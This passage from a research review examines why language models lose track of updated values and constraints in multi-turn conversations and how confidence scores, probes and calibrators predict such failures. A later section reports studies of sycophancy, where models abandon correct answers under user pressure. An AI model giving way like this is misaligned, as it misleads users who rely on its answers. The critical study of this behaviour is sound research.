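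Suppose c is 1 and there are four old values with scores of 0. The current value gets more attention than any single old value, but its share is 2.72 / 6.72, or about 40%, so the model gives an outdated answer 60% of the time. Real models have many layers and can do better, but their errors look similar. When the researchers repeatedly reassigned a variable, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of that same variable. In the preference conversations, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, after adjustment for length.

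That difference might also serve as a warning sign, but measuring it requires access to the model's internals and a way to locate the old and current values in the transcript. Even then, a model could pass a check made when the update arrives and still fail later. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, the researchers replaced part of the internal representation of an update with its counterpart from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first.

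Mentioning an old value again can make a model more likely to answer with it, even when the user clearly labels it as out of date. When such a reminder was moved closer to the question, Qwen gave the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, although GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. The effect of repetition may partly explain why Ye and colleagues got better results on changing values when they deleted the models' own replies, which had often repeated the old figures.

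### Three ways to leave out a requirement

Models also leave requirements out of a query altogether. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions into three profiles with the help of two measurements. The first is the slot probe's estimate of the probability that the missing slot is active. They count a slot as active at 0.70 or above and as inactive at 0.30 or below. For the second, they give the model the slot's name and compare the probability of the current value with that of its strongest competitor:

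margin = log P(current value) − log P(strongest competing value)

When a model leaves out a requirement, the omission has the structure profile if the slot is inactive. It has the binding profile if the slot is active but the margin favours a competing value. It has the deployment profile if the slot is active and the margin does not favour a competing value, so the model seems to have what it needs but still leaves the requirement out. The remaining cases, about a third of Qwen-7B's omissions, are ambiguous.

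The researchers then kept the beginning of the model's query, added only the name of the missing slot and let the model write the value. They counted a repair as successful if the model wrote the current value.

| Profile | Qwen-7B omissions | Repaired in Qwen-7B | Repaired in Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 48.6% |
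| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 13.3% |

In all six models with complete results, the repair worked more often for the deployment profile than for structure. This difference is partly built in, because a case counts as deployment only if the model does not favour a wrong value once it has the slot's name, and the repair supplies that name. But Llama-8B still failed in half of its deployment cases after the repair. The binding figures rest on few examples. The mix of profiles also varies widely between models. Deployment accounted for 55% of omissions in OLMo-7B and 11% in Mistral-7B, so a predictor that catches only this profile would be much more useful for OLMo-7B.

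In the hotel conversation, a deployment failure would occur if the model searched for a cheap hotel in the centre without including parking, even though the slot probe marked parking as active. A predictor could catch this by comparing the probe's list of active slots with the draft query. The controller that Dokme and Heck built on these readouts does something similar. Token probabilities are less promising here because the query contains no parking token whose probability could be low. Any uncertainty would have to appear in the probabilities of the tokens where the model moved on to another slot or ended the query.

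A structure failure can produce the same query, but this time the probe marks parking as inactive. Because the probe and the query agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the failure. The predictor would have to find the request for parking in the user's messages, using either fixed rules or a separate model that tracks requirements.

In a binding failure, the slot probe correctly marks the area as active, but the model would fill the slot with "north". Predicting this failure requires knowing which area currently applies and which one the model favours. The researchers took the current value from the dataset's annotations, which a deployed system does not have. Such a system could instead measure the margin between "north" and "centre", without needing to identify the right one, and treat a small margin as a sign of doubt. This would miss confident mistakes, as checking for agreement among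 samples does.

### Stating a rule and then breaking it

Researchers can't run probes on most commercial models, but they can ask a model to state a requirement and check whether its answers follow that requirement. Zhu and Yuan (2026) did this with seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. Each conversation set one lasting rule, such as a reply format, and then moved on to other requests. Zhu and Yuan then made two copies of the conversation, continuing with the next request in one and asking the model to restate the rule in the other.

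The models failed on 79 of 875 replies, and in 70 of those cases they could still state the rule. Zhu and Yuan call this "state integrity collapse", which sounds broader than their results. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, and average performance hardly changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). In 27 of the 32 failures by other models, the model could still state the rule. Some of the failures may not be broken rules, because the main score also counts a reply as a failure if it follows the rule but handles the user's latest request badly. In a follow-up with conversations of up to 50 turns, the models at turn 50 recalled every numerical rule but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting within the reply, which a model might also get wrong in a single prompt.

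*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides stronger evidence that conversation itself can cause such failures. Seven models wrote research proposals from a brief with fixed constraints, either in one go or over six turns in which the user kept asking for something more novel or more rigorous. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in one go, even though the models could restate the brief almost perfectly throughout.

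Estimates for individual models depend heavily on which model judges the runs. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but did not fully respect them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In about nine in ten of the runs that Opus identified, the model had stretched a constraint rather than clearly broken it.

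Asking a model to repeat its instructions is a poor way to predict failure. In Zhu and Yuan's test, this would have caught only 9 of 79 failures.

Writing out the requirements doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) gave four open models 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and logic grids, with new constraints at every turn. Software kept a list of the constraints extracted so far and checked whether the list was consistent and whether the answer satisfied it. An inconsistent list counted as a contradiction. If the list was consistent but the answer violated it, Kawada called the error drift. After up to two attempts at repair, drift made up 98% to 100% of the remaining errors.

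That proportion is less striking than it looks, because the puzzles never contain incompatible constraints. An accurate list therefore cannot contradict itself, and three of the four models produced no more than four inconsistent lists in the repair experiment. Accuracy fell steeply with depth, from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth for gpt-oss-120b. Kawada describes drift as forgetting, but a seating plan with a dozen rules is also harder to solve than one with two. When the models received the list of constraints at every turn, their accuracy changed by at most about three points in either direction. If forgetting were the main problem, the list should have helped more. The experiment shows that models often answer wrongly despite a correct record, but many of the errors may be failures of reasoning rather than forgetting.

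Smaller models can struggle to produce a correct record of the user's instructions. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 240 conversations in which the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. The model followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. When it was asked to list the current rules before each reply, its lists matched the true state only 0.3% of the time, and the share of rules it followed over the whole conversation fell from 79.3% to 58.7%. An exact match was hard to achieve because the list also had to include every withdrawn rule, and the model always left that part empty. Even so, a predictor that relied on these lists would be using inaccurate information.

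After training, the model wrote an exactly correct list for 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn rules 25.8% of the time, up from 11.0% before. A further round of training, on pairs of replies that did and did not follow a withdrawn rule, reduced this to 4.2% and left the accuracy of the lists almost unchanged. Keeping track of the rules and obeying them were therefore separate abilities in this model. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list that named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, it followed those rules 33.3% of the time. This fits the evidence that old information keeps influencing a model when the text mentions it again.

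Most of the detailed evidence about causes comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models handle simple updates much better but can still fail when the updates are complicated. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus 4.8's failures occurred because it ran out of output length. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave them the current state directly. Outside researchers cannot probe the internals of either model, so they cannot tell whether the right answer was still readable there when the models failed.

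## Confidence scores as information arrives turn by turn

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang et al., January 2026) is the first systematic study of how scores such as verbal confidence, self-consistency and P(True) change as a conversation supplies more information. Users in the tests only add clues, and never change a requirement or push back against an answer. Zhang and colleagues want a score's average at each stage of the conversation to match the share of answers that are right, and they want the score to rise as useful clues arrive.

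### Measuring confidence over turns

Ordinary calibration error groups answers by their confidence. Zhang and colleagues instead group them by how much of the conversation has passed, so that turn 2 of 4 and turn 5 of 10 fall into the same group. Their measure, InfoECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over B such groups:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

To check whether confidence rises, they use Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

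τ = (pairs where the later turn has higher confidence − pairs where it has lower confidence) / all pairs

This measure is 1 if confidence rises at every turn, 0 if there is no overall trend, and −1 if it falls at every turn. The researchers average it over conversations and multiply both measures by 100.

Suppose a model tries to name a city in many five-turn conversations, and its accuracy rises from 0% at the first turn to 80% at the last. The table compares three hypothetical confidence scores. For simplicity, each score has the same value at a given turn in every conversation.

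| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | InfoECE | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | | |
| Overconfident score | 50 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 90 | 35 | 80 |
| Constant score | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Turn counter | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

The overconfident score differs from accuracy by 50, 50, 35, 30 and 10 points, an average of 35. It rises in nine of its ten pairs of turns and falls in one (from 60 to 55), so τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, or 80 after multiplying by 100. The constant score has a better InfoECE, although it carries no information.

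The turn counter gets perfect InfoECE and τ without using any of the clues. It also gives right and wrong guesses at the same turn the same score, so it can't distinguish them. InfoECE and τ therefore can't show that a score predicts failure. Showing that would require a measure such as AUROC computed within each turn, which the study does not report.

A perfect τ is also a questionable goal. If a new clue rules out the city the model had guessed with fairly high confidence, confidence in the next guess should probably be lower.

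### The guessing games

Zhang and colleagues built two of their four datasets, 20Q and GUESS, by having two language models play a game. One model, the hinter, knows a secret thing in 20Q or a secret city in GUESS, and gives one helpful hint per turn without making the answer obvious. Hints in 20Q are yes-or-no questions with their answers, while GUESS also allows open questions. After each hint, the other model, the guesser, gives its best guess and says whether other answers still fit. The game ends when the guess is right and the guesser sees no alternative. The researchers discarded games that never reached this point, which left 1,848 turns about 226 things and 1,625 turns about 223 cities.

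The other two datasets, GRACE and TRICKME, are existing collections of quiz questions whose clues go from obscure to easy. One GRACE question, whose answer is Coltrane, begins with a musician who arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends with the saxophonist behind the album *Giant Steps*. Such a question has a single answer from the start, and the later clues make it easier to find. TRICKME's question writers tried to lead models into confident mistakes while keeping the questions solvable for humans.

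The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The models read a recorded conversation up to a given turn, made a guess and then rated it. They did not play the games themselves. The example prompts contain only the clues, not the model's earlier guesses.

### Is it true, or do the clues prove it?

The study also introduces a score called P(Sufficient). It works like P(True), but the question in the prompt is whether the clues are enough to conclude that the answer is exactly this one, rather than whether the answer is true. The model should choose "no" if the clues leave alternatives open or contradict the answer.

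P(True) and P(Sufficient) should differ when a model makes a lucky guess. In one GUESS conversation, the clues after four turns are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, but the clues fit Chiang Mai in Thailand just as well, so a model that guessed Bogor would be right even though the clues are insufficient. If these were the only two candidates left, a good P(True) would be about 0.5, because the guess has an even chance of being right, and a good P(Sufficient) would be close to 0.

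P(Sufficient) is therefore better suited to deciding whether to ask another question than to estimating whether an answer is right. A system that used it to predict failure would falsely flag the correct guess of Bogor. Although InfoECE compares P(Sufficient) with correctness, P(Sufficient) can still score well in these games because guesses made on insufficient clues are usually wrong.

### How the scores compared

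Verbal confidence and P(True) were badly overconfident, with InfoECE (calibration error) mostly between 40 and 80. Llama 3.1 70B guessed only 18.6% of the cities correctly, and its stated confidence had an InfoECE of 65.52, or 70.16 when it reasoned step by step first. P(Sufficient) reduced the error to 5.27. P(Sufficient) also rose steadily over the turns for Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS, with a τ of 83.76, compared with 12.52 for self-consistency.

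P(Sufficient) did not score best for every model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistency had a better InfoECE on every dataset except GUESS, with a large difference on 20Q (18.05 against 41.08). For Qwen2.5-72B, P(True) was slightly better calibrated on 20Q and GRACE. For Qwen2.5-7B, on each of the four datasets, at least one of the two versions of verbal confidence had a higher τ than P(Sufficient).

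Low accuracy also makes the InfoECE figures hard to interpret. A method that gave every answer a confidence score of zero would have an InfoECE roughly equal to the model's average accuracy, which on GUESS was between 13% and 19%. P(Sufficient) had a lower, and so better, InfoECE than this only for Llama 3.1 70B. For the other three models, its InfoECE was between 26.63 and 35.17, so scoring every answer zero would have looked better calibrated.

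All the scores rose more steadily when they measured confidence in the true answer instead of the model's current guess. For Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS, P(Sufficient) reached a τ of 93.91. The scores can therefore partly track how well the clues fit the right city, even when the model guesses another. A deployed system doesn't have the right answer, so it can't use this method directly, though it might compare the scores of several candidate answers.

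### Hints that carry no information

Confidence might rise just because the conversation has grown longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with a placebo, a question and answer that add no useful information, such as that the city has roads. They measured how much the model's confidence changed after the real hint and after the placebo. The table gives the average changes on GUESS, in percentage points.

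| Model | P(True), placebo | P(True), real hint | P(Sufficient), placebo | P(Sufficient), real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +11.75 | +9.69 | +1.70 | +9.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.02 | +7.01 | −11.30 | +13.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.78 | +10.32 | −21.34 | +4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +14.61 | +29.27 | −11.80 | −12.98 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, P(True) rose by 14.61 points after a placebo turn that carried no information, half the rise after a real hint. With Llama 3.1 8B, the placebo raised P(True) more than the real hint did. But the effect depends on the format. On 20Q, P(True) fell by an average of 3.91 points after a placebo.

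The researchers designed the test on the principle that a good score should barely change after a placebo, a turn that adds no useful information. Across the two games, P(Sufficient) changed significantly after a placebo in six of eight cases, always downward. The researchers nevertheless treat this as a strength because the score penalises useless turns. But learning that a city has roads doesn't make the earlier clues any less sufficient, so the fall is a mistake, though a safer one than a rise because it would lead a system to ask another question.

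P(Sufficient) separated real hints from placebos better than any other score. Averaged over the four models, its change after a real hint was 14 points higher than after a placebo on GUESS and 16 points higher on 20Q. The differences for P(True) were 8 and 4 points.

The exception is Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS, where P(Sufficient) fell slightly more after a real hint than after a placebo. This is hard to reconcile with the τ of 83.76 for the same model and dataset, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain it. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they describe P(Sufficient) as "robustly tracking evidence accumulation", which is too strong given this result.

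### Why this is not a test for lost state

Zhang and colleagues also had a model condense the clues into a short summary, which they gave to the tested models as a single prompt, much like a consolidated prompt. Accuracy with the summary differed from accuracy in the conversation by less than one point on average, and the largest differences they mention are about two points. Accuracy fell much more in the sharded conversations of Laban and Hayashi.

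The researchers suggest that their tasks need less complicated arithmetic. Another possible explanation is that no clue replaces an earlier one, and a wrong guess at turn 2 is not in the history at turn 3, so the model cannot build on it. The averages could be similar even if some conversations fail where the summary succeeds and others succeed where it fails. Still, there is little sign that the conversation format caused many errors.

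The study therefore shows how well confidence tracks evidence, but not whether it reveals that a model has lost a constraint or is using an outdated value. In the hotel conversation, a model that mistakenly takes "north" to be the current area might also judge that the conversation contains enough information to establish it. P(Sufficient) is more promising for detecting answers given too early. In the snowball problem, a low score before the user mentions melting would be a good reason to wait.

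Replacing the conversations with summaries barely affected accuracy, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average P(Sufficient) on 20Q from 63.13 to 13.23. A threshold chosen on summaries would therefore not work on conversations containing the same facts.

According to an appendix to the paper, summaries improve the calibration of P(Sufficient) in larger models and worsen it in smaller ones. However, the appendix seems to have the labels of the two Llama models swapped. It lists an InfoECE of 34.70 for the 70B model on GUESS conversations, close to the 35.17 listed for the 8B model in the main results, and the average confidences in the main text are consistent with the main results. If the labels are swapped, summaries improved calibration in the smaller Llama and worsened it in the larger one, so the results don't support the claimed effect of size.

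Medical conversations are a harder test because an early answer can do harm. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence in 1,035 cases over several turns. Asking for the diagnosis later raised the accuracy of a model's first diagnosis by up to 62.6%. In psychiatry, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) also found that premature diagnoses were less accurate. Changing the prompt mostly made models withhold a diagnosis too often instead.

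Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 confidence scores after models had seen between 1% and 100% of a patient's information. No family of scores was reliable across all three datasets, partly because a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said while other diseases fit it too. Their own method handles missing information explicitly, unlike most of the other scores. It retrieves a description of the suspected disease and has the model mark which symptoms the patient's account supports, contradicts or leaves out. On one dataset with Llama 3.1, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average AUROC of the 27 scores.

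### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the placebo test exactly on 2026 models, but several studies cover parts of it. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro neutral follow-up questions, such as requests for more detail. Between the first and fifth turns, stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini. The test used only 15 questions per model. Confidence on factual and technical questions was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise.

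A model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but only 81% to 83% were right.

P(True) does not rise with every extra turn. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 trivia questions and then simply asked it to answer again. The model's stated confidence fell by 10 points, its length-normalised likelihood rose by 14, and P(True) rose by less than one. In four other models, P(True) moved by no more than three points. These results may differ from those in GUESS because a placebo hint there has the same form as a real one, while a request to answer again doesn't look like evidence.

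The closest follow-up on recent models is *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026). Li, Shung and Stadie tested Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models, including Qwen3.8-27B, with extended reasoning turned off. Their score is also a probability that the information is sufficient, but the model gives it before proposing any answer. They varied which evidence was present instead of adding clues in a fixed order.

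One of the questions asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, another names Ali as the first convert, and a third names the arbitrator. The model always saw three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones replacing any of these that were withheld, so it couldn't tell from the number of paragraphs how much of the relevant information it had.

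On questions of this type, the untrained score rose with every relevant paragraph. With the first two, it reached 0.71, although the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. Li and colleagues then sampled ten answers for each set of evidence and trained the score to match the share that were correct. After training, the score stayed at 0.16 until the last paragraph appeared. The AUROC on this dataset rose from 0.738 to 0.830 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.750 to 0.787 for Kimi K2.6.

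They also prove that calibration alone does not make a score follow the evidence. For a single question with several sets of evidence, the squared error of the score splits into two terms:

average squared error = (average confidence − average success rate)² + variance of (confidence − success rate)

Suppose a model never succeeds with three sets of evidence and succeeds 80% of the time with a fourth. A score of 0.2 for all four is perfectly calibrated because the average success rate is 0.2. But the variance term is 0.12, and no other constant score would reduce it. The score has to change when the decisive evidence arrives. Requiring this is more reasonable than requiring confidence to rise steadily, because confidence should change only as much as the chance of success, which may fall.

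The trained score worked less well on unfamiliar material. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on one set of medical cases and tested on another, its trained score ranked the cases better than the untrained score did, but the probabilities stayed close to the success rate of the training set. All of the evidence was also in a single prompt, so the results don't show whether the score would detect that a model has lost track of something said earlier in a conversation.

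## Predicting when a model gives way to a challenge

The guessing games test how a model's confidence responds to helpful clues. Users also object to answers, and a model may then abandon a correct answer even though it has received no new information. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", across ten models and seven classification tasks.

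Before the model replies to an objection, a predictor can try to forecast whether the model will give way. After the reply, any change in the answer is visible, but it may be a correction, so the predictor can try to judge whether the new answer is wrong.

### How often models give way

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) and a set of clinical cases from the JAMA journals. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later turn proposed another wrong answer and asked the model whether to stick or switch. The model got credit only if it kept the right answer to the end. The control presented all the options in one prompt.

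Models did worse in conversation by an average of 16.4 points on MedQA, 13.5 on the JAMA cases and 17.3 on MedMCQA. The researchers call this loss the "conversation tax". At least 14 of the 17 models did worse in conversation on each benchmark.

In a second test, the first turn offers one wrong answer and "none of the above". If the model rightly abstains, the next turn suggests either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table gives results on MedQA, in percent.

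| Model | Right from one prompt | Right throughout the conversation | Leaves abstention for a wrong answer | Leaves abstention for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 |

Guo and colleagues describe models as "blind switching" when they accept right and wrong suggestions at nearly equal rates. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 did this, as did the two models with 1 billion parameters. The average model accepted right suggestions far more often than wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 accepted almost only right ones. On the harder JAMA cases, though, GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of the wrong suggestions.

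The three larger Qwen 3 models may have been choosing almost at random, perhaps because of the answer format. They accepted about half of the suggestions, and all three kept the right answer throughout in about 6% of MedQA conversations and 13% of the others. Coin tosses would come out right four times in a row 6.25% of the time and three times in a row 12.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that blind switching comes from a habit of agreeing with users, but a model that simply agreed would accept nearly every suggestion. Since the three Qwen models account for some of the largest losses, the average conversation tax may be partly an artefact.

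Guo and colleagues report that models lose twice as much, 32.4 points on MedQA, when they have to defend an abstention against several wrong suggestions. This figure also needs caution, because their single-prompt baseline figures for abstention are identical to the accuracies from the ordinary questions, down to the last digit. The conversation results are still informative without that baseline. The average model maintained its abstention to the end in only 25% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 69.5%.

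### Objecting and suggesting an answer

The challenge in the medical test always includes an alternative answer. Tran tested the objection and the suggestion separately and found that the suggestion had most of the effect. Stating an answer moved the models towards it whether or not the user also said they were wrong. "I think that's wrong" on its own shifted models away from some correct answers but almost never corrected wrong ones. Of 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, asking again up to turn 5 corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

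In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested a bare objection and got a very different result from Tran's. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then read, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With only 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Tran's models had to answer briefly and had no list of options to reconsider, which probably explains much of the difference.

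Whether an objection helps on balance depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the accuracy before the objection, k the share of right answers lost and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Accuracy rises when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%, and the model started at 66%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so the same rates could lower its accuracy.

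Predicting that a model will change its answer is different from predicting that it will make an error, because the change may correct a mistake. Some training labels don't separate the two. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the benchmark SycEval counts any change in correctness after a rebuttal as sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, even if the model goes from wrong to right. A predictor trained on this combined label would also flag good corrections.

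Whether a model gives way also depends on the kind of challenge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven frontier models and found almost no relation between their rankings under an opposing opinion and their rankings under a bare challenge such as "are you sure?" A predictor that works for bare challenges could therefore fail when the user proposes an answer.

### Warning signs before the objection

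Models give way more often on answers to which they first assigned a lower probability. Lee used the probability of the chosen letter at the first turn to predict which right answers the model would later abandon. In Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.747 with short replies and 0.797 with long ones. Adding a probe on the hidden activations raised these to 0.804 and 0.841. The probe also improved prediction in one of two runs with OLMo-2 7B, but showed no gain in the other, which had only 58 abandoned answers. On its own, the probe never clearly beat the first-turn probability, so most of the usable signal was available without access to activations.

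This prediction is about as good as semantic entropy is on ordinary questions, and it is made before the user objects. The model's first answer often shows some doubt, which becomes clearer after the objection.

But models also abandon many right answers they were confident in. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports the same pattern in frontier models. Pressure had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided, but in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions the model had answered with certainty. A threshold on first-turn confidence would miss these failures.

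Lee also tested whether giving way and correcting oneself come from the same tendency. He trained a probe only on wrong first answers, to distinguish those the model kept from those it corrected, and then applied it to right answers. With short replies, its AUROC for predicting abandoned answers was between 0.57 and 0.69 across the three models. Steering also suggested a shared tendency. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, adding a fixed direction to its activations cut abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. With long replies, the probe did not improve on predictions from first-turn confidence. The activations it read were the same in both conditions, because they came before the reply, so the difference must come from the reasoning that followed.

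### Confidence after persuasion

Once the model has replied to the challenge, a predictor can score the new answer. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the guessing games) measured how well this works in the study of calibration across turns mentioned earlier. They asked short factual questions and followed each answer with a random message that questioned it, appealed to majority opinion, insulted the model or suggested a wrong answer. Their measure, ECE@T, is expected calibration error computed only on the answers at turn T. Pooling the turns can hide poor calibration at one of them, because overconfidence at one turn may cancel underconfidence at another.

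For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error of the length-normalised likelihood rose between the first and second turns by 20 points on trivia and 14 on science questions. On Natural Questions it rose by 10.3 points according to the paper's text and 10.85 according to its results table. The model had become overconfident, which would happen even if its confidence stayed the same, because persuasion led it to replace many right answers with wrong ones.

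In some conversations, however, confidence rose, and 23.7% of these went from a right answer to a wrong one. Rising confidence therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep a right answer. Showing that it is a warning sign would require comparing this percentage with the one for conversations in which confidence fell.

A further experiment suggests that the conversation itself inflates the likelihood. The researchers rescored the same later answers with only the original question as context. On trivia, the error at the second turn fell from 26.4 points to 8.1. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.4 to 24.7, and for Gemma 2 9B from 15.5 to 10.3. When a user has just proposed an answer, the text makes a repetition of it easy to predict, whether or not the answer is right. Leaving the argument out when scoring is a simple remedy for trivia, where the question contains all the relevant information.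 It would not work for the hotel search, because the user's later messages are part of the task.

In Tran's trivia conversations, by contrast, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer for a wrong one that the user had suggested. It hardly moved when the user agreed with the answer. The model could evidently still detect that the answer it had just adopted was wrong. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that P(True) had a calibration error of 38 points at the second turn for the same model, also on trivia, so anyone choosing a signal by calibration would have rejected it. P(True) may be one of the better signals for detecting when a model gives up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, though Tran measured it on only 200 questions and one model.

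A probe trained on first answers was less dependable. Tran froze such a probe and applied it after the user's second message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when the model repeated a wrong one, so the score seemed to track whether the model was settled on an answer. This pattern did not recur in four other models on held-out questions.

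### What a trained calibrator learns

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair confidence with MTCal, a small neural network that reads the model's last-layer activations, averaged over the tokens, and outputs a new confidence score. Training has three steps:

1. At each turn, sort the answers into bins by their old confidence, the length-normalised likelihood.
2. Compute the share of right answers in each bin.
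3. Train the network to output that share for every answer in the bin.

The loss is the squared distance from the target, averaged over the turns of each conversation and then over conversations:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (accuracyₜₖ − cᵢₜ)²

where cᵢₜ is the new score for conversation i at turn t, and accuracyₜₖ is the share of right answers in bin k, the one that the answer fell into.

Suppose two answers at turn 2, one right and one wrong, both have an old confidence of about 0.85, and 60% of the answers in their bin are right. Both get a target of 0.6, so the loss rewards the network for correcting the general level of confidence at that turn and penalises it for telling the two answers apart. The network might still learn to separate some answers, because it receives the activations and can't reproduce the bins exactly, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

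The results for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia fit this reading. All figures are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Score | ECE at turn 1 | ECE at turn 2 | ECE over all turns | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 6.43 | 26.41 | 9.36 | 22.17 |
| Same network, bins pooled over turns | 6.60 | 21.29 | 8.36 | 22.55 |
| MTCal | 5.04 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 20.01 |

The calibration error over all turns fell by almost two thirds, but the Brier score fell by only a tenth. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Up to small effects of binning, it splits into three parts:

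Brier score = miscalibration − separation + p(1 − p)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Separation is high when answers with different confidence scores also differ in accuracy. If every answer gets the same score p, the overall share of right answers, both miscalibration and separation are zero.

A rough calculation suggests that better calibration alone could account for only part of MTCal's gain. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were equal in every bin, reducing it from 9.36 to 3.29 points would lower the Brier score by about 0.8 points. The score actually fell by 2.2, which leaves 1.4 unexplained. On Natural Questions, the Brier score fell much further, from 31.31 to 22.78, but the old confidence was so badly calibrated that the same calculation accounts for 7.2 of the 8.5 points. The rest of the improvement might reflect better separation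 of right and wrong answers, or only the fact that answers after a challenge are wrong more often, which a turn counter could also capture.

The middle row of the table also supports this point, since that version improved the calibration error but worsened the Brier score. Zhang and colleagues do not report AUROC for any of these scores, so MTCal's value for detecting errors remains unknown.

The test conversations may also be easier than they look. Each one ended when the model changed its answer, and many more changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A rule that lowered confidence whenever the answer differed from the previous one would therefore do fairly well. In the paper's example, the model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model repeats the name under pressure. When the model switches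 to Henry of Grosmont, confidence drops to 0.44. The drop is correct, but the simple rule would also have lowered confidence there. The researchers also use the calibrated score to guide the model's wording, in a method called ConfChat.

### Using what the user says about their own confidence

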